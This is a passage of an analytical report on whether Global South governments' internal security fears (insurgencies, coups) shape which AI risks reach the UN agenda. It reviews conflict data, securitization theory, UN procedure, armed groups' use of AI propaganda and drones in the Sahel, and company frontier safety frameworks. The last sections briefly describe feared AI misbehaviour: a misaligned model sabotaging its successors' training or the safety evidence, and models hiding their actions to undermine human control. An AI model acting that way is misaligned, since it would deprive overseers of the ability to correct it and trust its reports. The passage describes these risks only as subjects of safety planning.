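# How the security priorities of Global South governments shape which AI risks get international attention

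## What are internal security threats, and how does a danger reach the UN's agenda?

An internal security threat is a danger to a state or its government that arises inside the state's borders. The main examples are insurgencies, terrorist campaigns and coups. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America fear these more than invasion by a neighbour, and their diplomats bring that experience to the United Nations (UN), where several bodies now discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Major powers and the companies that build the most capable AI systems speak more often of other dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, AI help with biological weapons, or strategic rivalry. Governments therefore bring different fears to the meetings where they decide which AI risks deserve a resolution, an expert panel or a budget. One hypothesis is that the security priorities of Global South governments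 shape which AI risks get international attention.

In the AI debate, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot withdraw access. A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what means and how badly. Planners at AI companies use threat models to decide what to guard against, and armies fighting insurgents in effect do the same.

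### Which governments face internal threats

The Global South consists of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. At the UN, many of them coordinate through the Group of 77, a negotiating group of more than 130 members, or through the Non-Aligned Movement, which grew out of many states' refusal to join either side in the Cold War. They do not act as one bloc. India has nuclear weapons and a large software industry, Singapore is richer than most of Europe, and Burkina Faso's army does not control much of the countryside. Members of the Group of 77 bargain over the text of its joint statements on AI, so a reader learns little from them about what any one member, such as Niger, wants.

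The hypothesis depends most on a smaller set of states that fight insurgencies or are exposed to coups. The ranks below come from the *Global Terrorism Index 2026 map poster* (2026) by the Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a research institute in Sydney that scores countries each year on the impact of terrorism.

| State | Terrorism rank, 2026 | Main armed opponents | Successful coups, 2020–2025 |
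|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1 | Pakistani Taliban, Baloch separatists | 0 |
| Burkina Faso | 2 | JNIM (an al-Qaeda affiliate), Islamic State | 2 |
| Niger | 3 | JNIM, Islamic State | 1 |
| Nigeria | 4 | Boko Haram, Islamic State | 0 |
| Mali | 5 | JNIM, Islamic State, Tuareg separatists | 2 |
| Somalia | 7 | al-Shabaab | 0 |
| DR Congo | 8 | M23, Allied Democratic Forces | 0 |
| Colombia | 9 | National Liberation Army, FARC dissidents | 0 |

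India belongs with them because it has fought Kashmiri separatists and Maoist rebels for decades. Even these governments have less in common than the table suggests. Colombia, India and Nigeria elect their leaders, while soldiers rule Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Some of the threats they face are also partly external. Rwanda backs the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, and Pakistan's militants cross the Afghan border in both directions.

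### Conflict, terrorism and coups in numbers

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, is the standard source on armed conflict. It recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in a series that begins in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states. The other 57, close to nine in ten, were between a government and an armed group, meaning an organised force outside state control that uses violence for political ends. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a paper for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries. Africa had the most conflicts of this kind, followed by Asia, DW reported from the same research.

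Deaths are distributed differently. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths worldwide. A Polish diplomat who puts interstate war first and a Nigerien diplomat who puts insurgency first can therefore both cite Uppsala's data. Interstate war is also spreading in the Global South. The world had two interstate conflicts in 2023 and eight in 2025, and PRIO lists fighting between India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia. The Indian and Pakistani governments have to plan for both foreign armies and rebels, so they are hard to place in any theory that classifies states by a single main threat.

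Terrorism kills far fewer people, and most of the deaths occur in a few countries. IEP counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, 28 per cent fewer than in 2024, and 2,944 incidents, the fewest since 2007, according to ASIS International's *Terrorism Dropped in 2025*. Just under 70 per cent of the deaths occurred in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service. Pakistan had more than 1,000 deaths. Burkina Faso's toll fell from 1,532 to 846, according to Vision of Humanity's *Countries most impacted by terrorism in 2026*.

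A government may be no safer when its death toll falls. allAfrica's *Why the Sahel Is Now the World's Deadliest Region for Terrorism* quotes an analyst who pointed out that kidnappings of foreigners in Mali and Niger reached a record in 2025 and that militants had become more active around major towns. The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, accounted for about one per cent of the world's terrorism deaths twenty years ago.

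Political scientists Powell and Thyne, whose dataset is the usual reference on coups, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. They call it successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* lists eleven successful coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, with two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Niger, Sudan, Chad, Madagascar and Gabon. Five more attempts failed, the last in Benin in December 2025.

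Coup leaders now tend to stay in power. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites research showing that between 2002 and 2020 the median coup leader gave up power after 22 days. Since 2020 none has restored civilian rule, and in Chad and Gabon the coup leaders held elections that kept them in office. The UN Development Programme's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) reports that as of April 2026 the African Union had suspended six member states over unconstitutional changes of government. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are among the six. They cannot take part in the African Union's decisions on AI, but they keep their seats and votes in the UN General Assembly.

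### Why some leaders look inward

*The Security Problematic of the Third World* (Ayoob, 1991) is the classic account of this inward attention. ("Third World" was the Cold War name for roughly what people now call the Global South.) Ayoob observed that Western scholars' idea of security assumed that threats to a state come from outside it and are mainly military. Neither assumption held in most of the Third World. Leaders there felt insecure largely because of what was happening within their own borders, and foreign threats often became serious because a domestic conflict had given outsiders an opening.

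Ayoob therefore defined security by vulnerability. A problem counts as a security problem if it could bring down or badly weaken the state's territorial structure, its institutions or the regime that runs them. Debt or famine counts only when it becomes severe enough to have that political effect. Under this definition, a faked recording that sets off a mutiny is a security problem. Automation that puts clerks out of work is one only if the clerks threaten the government. An AI model in a Californian data centre that acts in ways its developers didn't intend hardly counts unless it can affect the state in question. The definition also treats danger to rulers as danger to the state, which helps rulers who want to present their opponents as a security threat.

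His explanation is that postcolonial governments have had too little time to build states. European rulers took three or four centuries to disarm local rivals, build administrations and win some loyalty from their subjects, often with great violence. Postcolonial governments have had three or four decades to do all of this at once, inside borders that colonial powers often drew for their own convenience. Many of their citizens do not accept the state as legitimate, which leads to armed challenges. *The Third World Security Predicament* (Ayoob, 1995) develops the comparison with Western Europe at book length.

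Time since independence does not fully explain these troubles. Latin American states became independent more than a century before most of Africa and still had similar troubles, which Ayoob attributed to the rigid social order that Spain and Portugal had left behind. The condition is also not permanent. Ayoob cited a study of Southeast Asian leaders, most of whom worried mainly about internal enemies in the 1980s, but in 2025 two of the region's states, Thailand and Cambodia, fought each other.

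Also in 1991, Steven David, another political scientist, explained what this means for foreign policy. He argued that balance-of-power theory, which holds that states seek allies against the foreign state that most threatens them, leaves out the domestic enemies most likely to kill or depose a Third World leader. Between 1945 and mid-1985, there were at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed ones in the Third World. A leader facing that danger weighs domestic and foreign enemies together and looks for the outside power most likely to keep him in office. David called this omnibalancing and used it to explain why Mengistu Haile Mariam's Ethiopia turned to the Soviet Union and why Anwar Sadat's Egypt left the Soviet Union for the United States.

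Niger is a recent example of both arguments. General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew an elected president in 2023 and blamed him for failing to contain the insurgents. The insurgents then widened their attacks, and they struck the capital in January and June 2026. On 29 August 2026 soldiers tried to remove Tchiani. Some of them came from units on the south-western front, where the army has taken some of its heaviest losses. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, describes a feedback loop in which insurgency helps to bring the military to power, and soldiers then mutiny when military rule cannot end the insurgency.

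Tchiani survived. Russia said its Africa Corps troops had helped repel the attempt, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026), and ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) also describes a Russian intervention. If David is right, any later vote Niger casts with Russia on AI may reflect either a judgement about AI and insurgents or an obligation to Russia for its protection, and the voting record would not show which.

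### How a fear becomes a shared problem

A government can fear something for years without anyone else treating it as urgent. In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, described how an issue comes to be treated as urgent, a process they call securitization. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation. If an audience accepts the claim, this permits urgent measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The idea draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that saying some things, such as "I promise", is itself an act. On this view, analysts should ask what calling an issue "security" accomplishes, and need not decide whether the threat is real.

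*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) sets out three conditions that help a claim about a security threat succeed: the speaker uses the language of survival and urgency, the speaker has authority with the audience, and the threat is easy to present as dangerous. Bombs are easier to present as dangerous than hypothetical software, and a government that has lost soldiers to terrorism can claim an authority on that subject that it could not claim on machine learning.

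Stritzel also found gaps in the theory. Its founders do not say clearly which audience matters when there are several, or how to tell that an audience is persuaded. They also assume that the audience accepts freely, so it is unclear how the theory applies when the speaker is a dictator. A junta may need no one's agreement to treat a rumour as a national emergency at home, but at the UN it has to persuade other governments. Which governments those are depends on the UN body it addresses.

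Securitization theory explains less about how ideas change as they travel between countries. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya argues that local actors rebuild foreign ideas to fit what they already believe, a process he calls localization. He rejects the view that they passively receive good global norms, or shared standards of behaviour. Local actors may use framing, which is naming and dramatising an issue to connect it with familiar concerns, or grafting, which is tying a new rule to an old one, as campaigners against chemical weapons did when they invoked the much older taboo on poison.

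Acharya's test case was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One proposal brought in "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe, under the new name "cooperative security". ASEAN's members accepted it and formed the core of a new security body for the wider region. Another proposal would have loosened their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. It failed, producing only a few weak instruments. Acharya argues that the outcomes depended on how far local actors could rework each idea to fit and strengthen the beliefs they already held.

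Weaker states also write their own rules. Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* examines rules that local actors create to protect their autonomy from dominance, neglect or abuse by stronger powers. Its main example is the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states, where Jawaharlal Nehru of India and other leaders worked against Cold War alliances. Acharya's account is a serious rival to the hypothesis, because it would explain why a government might resist foreign rules on frontier AI to stay independent, even if it faces no insurgency.

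### How UN bodies take up an issue

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Every UN member must carry out the Council's decisions. Putting a topic on the agenda also takes nine votes but is easier because no member can veto it. The presidency rotates monthly, and the country holding it can devote a meeting to a theme of its choice. A presidential statement carries political weight but is not a resolution. It requires consensus, so any of the fifteen members can block a phrase in it.

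One member, which diplomats call the penholder, usually drafts the Council's texts on a given country or theme. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the penholders for most topics, and the United States has long been the penholder for counter-terrorism. Elected members have less influence over wording, but they can call for meetings and propose amendments. Half of the states in the table above (Pakistan, Somalia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Colombia) have elected seats in 2026.

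Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations, but it can also create panels, commission reports from the Secretary-General, put an item on the agenda of its next session and approve the UN's budget. It can use these powers to give a passing concern a staff and a yearly meeting. Much of its work happens in committees on which every member state has a seat. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second with economic and development questions. Both decide by simple majority when they cannot reach consensus, and send their drafts to the full Assembly.

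Any member can table a draft in either committee. Many Second Committee drafts come from the Group of 77, whose members have more than enough votes to pass them. In the First Committee, individual states and small coalitions table many of the drafts, and votes are common. The choice of committee matters because the same technology can be presented as a weapon in the First Committee and as a benefit that poor countries lack in the Second. Different diplomats also handle it in each committee. Those in the First think of restraints on use, while those in the Second think of capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer states gain skills, equipment and institutions.

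### Three ways to shape attention, and a test

A government with a pressing fear can put the issue on the agenda by asking for a meeting, submitting a draft, or getting a sentence into a resolution that requires someone to report back. These steps leave good evidence, because researchers can see who called the meeting, who sponsored the draft, and whether the wording stayed in the final text.

It can also redefine an issue that others have raised. If "AI safety" in a text comes to mean keeping AI out of the hands of armed groups, or giving poor states safe access to it, the issue has changed under the same name, much as Acharya describes. The evidence is in the differences between drafts, in amendments, and in governments' explanations of their votes.

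A government can also withhold support from a rival issue by voting against a text, abstaining, declining to co-sponsor, or spending its few diplomats' time elsewhere. This is the hardest of the three methods to establish, because inaction without a stated reason is weak evidence. An abstention, for example, may express an objection, but it may also mean that a small mission had no instructions from its capital.

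Nearly every government condemns terrorism, so finding that governments with insurgencies talk about terrorists and AI would not be enough to support the hypothesis. It is more useful to compare these governments with peaceful states of similar income and region, such as Mali with Zambia. If both speak about AI in the same terms, and ask first for technology, training and respect for sovereignty, then poverty or a wish for autonomy explains their position better than internal threats do. If governments under attack put access to technology ahead of terrorism when speaking about AI, that would be even stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

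Another check is to find out who shaped the UN's response, and when. If the UN has strong institutions for dealing with terrorists' use of AI, the priorities of Global South governments may match that outcome without having caused it. The Security Council's penholders may have written the mandates, or the institutions may have existed before anyone in the Global South raised AI. Likewise, if the response to loss of control over AI is weak because the United States, China or Russia blocked stronger texts, the preferences of Niger or Somalia made little difference.

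Timing can also help, though less. A government that responds to danger at home should shift its emphasis as the danger changes. In 2025, allAfrica reported, deaths from terrorism rose by 46 per cent in Nigeria and nearly halved in Burkina Faso. Diplomatic positions change slowly, so one year of unchanged speeches would mean little. But if a government's speeches stayed the same through several years of a worsening war, it would be hard to argue that the war determines what the government says about AI.

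## How do insurgents, terrorists and coup plotters use AI?

Armed groups use AI mainly to make and translate propaganda. They also fly cheap drones, move money in cryptocurrency and use satellite internet in places without phone masts, and officials tend to group these technologies with AI. At a Security Council meeting in August 2026, the American delegate listed satellite communications, AI, drones and cryptocurrencies together, according to a United Nations transcript. Most of these technologies are not AI. A drone that a person steers by watching its camera is a remote-controlled aircraft, so rules on AI would do little to stop it, though a government may have good reason to fear it.

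Much of the public evidence comes from the UN's sanctions monitors, a team of experts who report every six months on al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their affiliates. Their thirty-seventh report, published in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), covers the second half of 2025. The monitors acknowledge that reliable data are hard to get. They rely on what governments tell them, so some of the evidence about an armed group comes from governments that want help against it. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a monitoring group that records individual attacks, provides a useful check on the evidence about drones.

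### Propaganda, translation and recruitment

The monitors found that terrorist groups had become more proficient with AI in late 2025, mostly in propaganda. The groups combined AI tools with visual effects in recruitment material and used AI-assisted translation to reach audiences in several languages quickly. But the monitors said this "did not represent a step change in capability".

The Islamic State has produced videos in English and other languages that use AI-generated news anchors. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, described one that appeared days after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall.

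The Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, compared how the different sides in Mali's war use generative AI, and allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) summarises its findings. The institute called JNIM's use rudimentary. It found AI-made posters, including one that advertised genuine footage from 25 April 2026. That day, JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group, killed Mali's defence minister and drove Malian and Russian troops out of the northern town of Kidal.

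Supporters of the FLA created "Azzghim", a realistic AI-generated Tuareg fighter whose attacks on Russia's Africa Corps circulated widely online. Using an invented character spares a real spokesman the risk of appearing in public.

Bakary Sambe, the institute's director, worries most that JNIM could use AI to tailor recruitment messages to different audiences in about fifteen Sahelian languages, with one appeal for young Fulani herders and another for poor young people in the cities. Dubbed audio would reach people who cannot read. JNIM has not yet done this, and the gain may be smaller than it sounds. The monitors noted that JNIM already runs channels aimed at local communities in languages such as Bambara, and a group that recruits locally already has people who speak the language, so AI would mostly let it produce more messages.

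Alexandre Zouev, the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief, said in February 2026 that terrorist groups increasingly use AI to radicalise and recruit people, UN News (2026) reported. In August, Carmen Cantor of the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which checks how states carry out the Security Council's counter-terrorism resolutions, gave the Council a similar warning. Neither the monitors nor Cantor estimated how many people had been recruited using AI. The monitors cited Indonesia's figure of 110 minors recruited through gaming platforms in 2025, but did not link it to AI. Such an estimate would be hard to make, because someone who joins JNIM after watching a video may have joined for pay, protection or revenge.

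### Drones in the Sahel, the Lake Chad Basin and Somalia

The evidence on drones is much better. In September 2023, JNIM flew a quadcopter over a rival militia in central Mali and dropped two home-made bombs, which failed to explode. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to ACLED data published in the Reuters article *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). *Jihadist groups pose a growing and expanding threat in Africa* (Adah, 2026) counts one JNIM drone attack in 2023, fewer than ten in 2024 and about 80 in 2025.

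*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), written for a Moroccan think tank, is the most detailed study of these attacks. The AI in the title is a simulation that helps defenders choose equipment. The published counts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Who carried out the attacks | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNIM | 187 attacks | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |
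| JNIM and the FLA | 235 attacks | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |
| Armed groups in seven West and Central African countries | 245 incidents | September 2023 to July 2026 | Lyammouri and Milnes |
| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | 15 attacks | 2024 to mid-November 2026 | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |

The FLA started using drones later than JNIM and became more skilled with them. Its spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians, who wanted to hurt Russian forces wherever they could, had trained its members on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel. The FLA's drone unit first used one-way attack drones in July 2024, against Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. Lyammouri and Milnes found that by June 2025 the unit was fitting anti-tank warheads to its drones.

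Armed groups now combine drones with ground assaults. On 28 September 2026, JNIM ambushed a Malian and Russian convoy near Niono in central Mali. Drones struck first and fighters followed, killing at least four Russians (Noude, 2026, *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*).

Around Lake Chad, drones remain a small part of the war. In their report to the UN Security Council, the monitors attributed more than 500 attacks to ISWAP between January and October 2025, only seven of which involved drones. ISWAP also uses drones to scout. In its analysis of the January 2026 assault on the airport at Niamey, Niger's capital, ACLED counted 16 drone incidents involving ISWAP since 2024, including six surveillance missions. Another Islamic State branch claimed the Niamey attack, but a video showed militants speaking Kanuri, a language more common near Lake Chad, so ISWAP's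 more experienced operators may have helped. Sources disagree about whether the drones at Niamey dropped anything or were used only for surveillance.

In Somalia, the monitors found al-Shabaab using drones for surveillance and trying to buy motors, frames and flight controllers, mostly from Yemen. Adah later reported that Yemen's Houthi movement had sent al-Shabaab weapons, including drones, in early 2026, and that the group was using drones for attacks as well as reconnaissance. The Pakistani Taliban (TTP) also have drones. *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, Chu Hai College's summary of the monitors' next report, mentions a new "TTP Air Force", though the name is little evidence of its capabilities.

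These weapons work partly because a drone costing a few hundred dollars can threaten an aircraft worth millions, and partly because defenders rarely counter them. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents. They think a shortage of drones limits the damage more than a shortage of skill does. According to Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026), Milnes told a conference in Morocco that the groups have no flight simulators and struggle to replace drones destroyed by heat, sand and failing batteries.

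### What would autonomy add?

Published accounts of these attacks describe drones with human pilots. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, the type that both sides have used in huge numbers in Ukraine, sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target. Software keeps the drone steady, and some models can fly to a set of coordinates, but neither function requires the drone to recognise what its camera shows.

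AI could take over more of the pilot's work in stages. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and image-recognition software steers the drone through the last stretch, even if the signal fails. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Drones could also communicate in flight and divide targets among themselves, so one person could launch many at once.

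Terminal guidance would help most against jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. But insurgents with good fibre-optic cable need AI less, because the cable carries the pilot's commands and leaves no radio signal to jam. Since July 2025, the FLA has had drones that trail a cable. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, a site with an integrated defence system stopped about 90 per cent of standard drones but only 51 per cent of those with a cable.

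Autonomy would also let a poorly trained operator hit a moving truck, but this advantage matters less as pilots improve, and they are improving quickly. Lyammouri and Milnes rated about 71 per cent of operators as basic in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. Autonomy might reduce the number of drones wasted on misses, but a group that is short of drones would still have to buy them.

The incident that sounds most like AI use was on 11 March 2026, when the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in northern Mali. A Russian air defence system intercepted most of the first wave but failed against the second. News reports called the attack a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word, but only to mean a large coordinated launch. They note that the attack does not meet the NATO and US Department of Homeland Security definitions, which require the drones to be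 autonomous and communicate with one another in flight.

None of these accounts documents an armed group using a drone that chose its own target, but this does not prove that no group has one. On video, a drone guided by software can look much like one flown by a good pilot, and investigators would usually need the wreckage to tell them apart. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used terminal guidance, and other drone techniques spread from Ukraine to Mali within months.

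### Money and attack planning

Armed groups in the Sahel raise most of their money by old methods. JNIM taxes gold mines and traders, charges road tolls, rustles livestock and kidnaps people. The monitors' report to the UN Security Council cites one ransom of about $50 million, reportedly for a member of a Gulf royal family whom JNIM abducted in September 2025. The new financial technologies the monitors describe are cryptocurrency and satellite internet. The Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate in eastern Congo, can now turn cryptocurrency into mobile money from camps without phone coverage. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan lost control of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency because the people who could open the digital wallets were under arrest.

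The monitors' pages on financing contain no case of fraud or fundraising that depended on AI. Cantor told the Council that terrorist groups use AI-enabled tools, among other means, to raise funds, but she gave no example. A cloned voice could help a group pose as a charity or a relative in trouble, as ordinary fraudsters already do. For now, a group that can collect a large ransom in cash has little reason to learn the technique.

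Evidence of AI in attack planning is also thin. France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, told the Security Council in September 2026 that extremists were exploiting new technology for recruitment, finance and attack planning, according to Channel Africa's *Terrorists turn global innovations into weapons, UN warns*. The monitors' closest example was in Somalia, where they found al-Shabaab using AI, encrypted messaging and satellite phones to protect its operations and avoid interception. They did not explain what the AI did, so it might have disguised voices or merely translated manuals.

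Police in Las Vegas said the US soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT for information about explosives. But he acted alone, and an insurgent group with experienced bomb-makers has less to learn from a chatbot than a beginner.

### Fake voices and coup rumours

AI could help coup plotters convince soldiers that a coup will succeed. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup try to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize the national broadcaster to make success look inevitable. In principle, a convincing fake of the army chief announcing his support could have the same effect without anyone capturing a building. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the African Union Commission, has warned of deepfakes that impersonate political figures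 to create confusion and unrest, according to Eastleigh Voice's *AU calls for stronger AI regulations to tackle terrorism and political instability*.

In 2023, during Sudan's civil war, an anonymous TikTok account posted what it called leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the president whom the army had overthrown in 2019. The BBC found that the voice was a clone and that some of the words matched broadcasts by a Sudanese commentator. Al-Bashir was reportedly ill and had been out of public view for about a year, so he could not easily deny that the recordings were real. The clips had hundreds of thousands of views, but no one showed that they had caused any army unit to move.

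In May 2025, online posts falsely announced a coup in Côte d'Ivoire. The government denied the reports, and President Alassane Ouattara soon appeared in public. The episode shows how widely a coup rumour can spread, but it is weak evidence about AI because an old video of burning buildings with a new caption can start the same rumour.

Fakes also protect rulers who took power in coups. In Burkina Faso, AI-made videos in 2025 showed foreign pop stars singing in praise of Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who seized power in 2022. In Mali, the Timbuktu Institute found that the ruling junta and Russia's Africa Corps used generative AI far more professionally than the insurgents. Some of the material in its study, including scenes of Malian victories, drew nearly five million views. allAfrica reported that deepfakes and coordinated posts portrayed Africa Corps favourably after the defeat at Kidal in April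 2026. Africa Corps also used AI to spread the claim that France and Ukraine had equipped the attackers.

View counts are the only effect anyone measured in the Sudanese and Malian cases, and they are a poor guide to influence because some viewers are abroad, some recognise the fake, and many already agree with its message. Showing that synthetic media helped or prevented a coup would require evidence about the people who decide the outcome, such as testimony from officers that a recording changed whom they obeyed.

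### Has AI changed the balance?

Insurgents have gained ground in the Sahel, partly because of drones. Governments there used to control the air, but now soldiers at bases far from the front have to watch for quadcopters. Mali's army depends heavily on aircraft, and ACLED noted that it had lost two helicopters to enemy fire within two weeks.

But much of the insurgents' success has nothing to do with drones or AI. From September 2025, JNIM fighters cut fuel supplies to Bamako, Mali's capital, by attacking convoys on the main roads and destroying hundreds of tankers. Adah attributes the growing strength of JNIM and its Islamic State rival partly to new technology, but also to more fighters, more varied income and better access to weapons, and describes drones as a relatively small part of their tactics. Nigeria's army is fighting several conflicts at once and lost a partner when Niger left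 their joint force in 2025. The Allied Democratic Forces fight mostly with small arms and blades, yet Adah ranks them second among armed groups by number of civilians killed in 2025.

There is strong evidence that cheap drones have helped insurgents in the Sahel, but only weak evidence that AI has. AI has made propaganda faster and cheaper to produce, but nobody has shown that it brought in many more fighters, and in Mali its most sophisticated users were on the government's side. This could change quickly if terminal guidance becomes standard in the commercial drones that insurgents already buy. Until then, a minister in Bamako or Niamey who ranks drones as the greatest danger is right about the war, but most of that danger does not come from AI.

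## Which dangers do AI companies and safety scientists plan for?

Leading AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind plan mainly for biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Each publishes a frontier safety framework that names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes what the company will do when a model crosses one. These frameworks mostly cover terrorists who might use an AI model to make a pathogen or a poison, and hardly mention those who might drop a home-made bomb from a quadcopter.

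The frameworks began as voluntary promises. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU). Companies' early choices about which dangers to track therefore affect more than the companies themselves.

### Three company frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

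| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Capabilities with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; stealth |
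| Imagined attacker | People with basic technical training; well-funded teams; the AI itself | Novices; experts; the AI itself | People with low to medium resources; the AI itself |
| Harm that counts | "Catastrophic"; for novel weapons, at least comparable to COVID-19 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", with no number, plus a lower level called "significant" |
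| What a crossing triggers | Stronger protections and a published risk analysis | Safeguards before release; at the top level, safeguards during development or a halt | Safeguards, a risk assessment and internal approval before release |

All three companies worry that AI will give attackers the skills they lack to make biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", covers a model that gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known weapon of this kind than the tools available in 2021. Its upper threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new one. Anthropic also separates known weapons from novel ones. For known weapons, it considers someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree. For novel ones, it considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that could use AI in place of a leading specialist, of whom there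 are perhaps a few hundred. For JNIM, which has income from ransoms, a lack of scientists would be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

OpenAI and Google have separate thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's four thresholds do not include them. To reach OpenAI's Critical level, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model it had rated at this level.

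All three companies also set thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research, because the other dangers could then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if for several months it lets the company make each model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

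In planning for loss of control, the companies focus mostly on what a model could do inside the company. Anthropic's main near-term worry is a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. More than 60 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deal with misalignment alone. Google tracks whether a model understands its situation and can hide its actions well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

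### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Companies rarely stop when a model crosses a risk threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra and went ahead with plans to release it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said in the framework's earlier version that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk".

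Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

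Anthropic has since announced that it has met its own threshold for AI research. In a filing to investors on 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under its policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by outside experts.

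Google sets an alert level slightly below each critical threshold so that it has time to respond. Once a model crosses the threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases the model to the public. In judging that risk, Google may consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less danger. This is reasonable for any single decision, but it lets one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. The problem is most serious with open-weight models because no one can recall them after release.

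### The four risks in the EU's code

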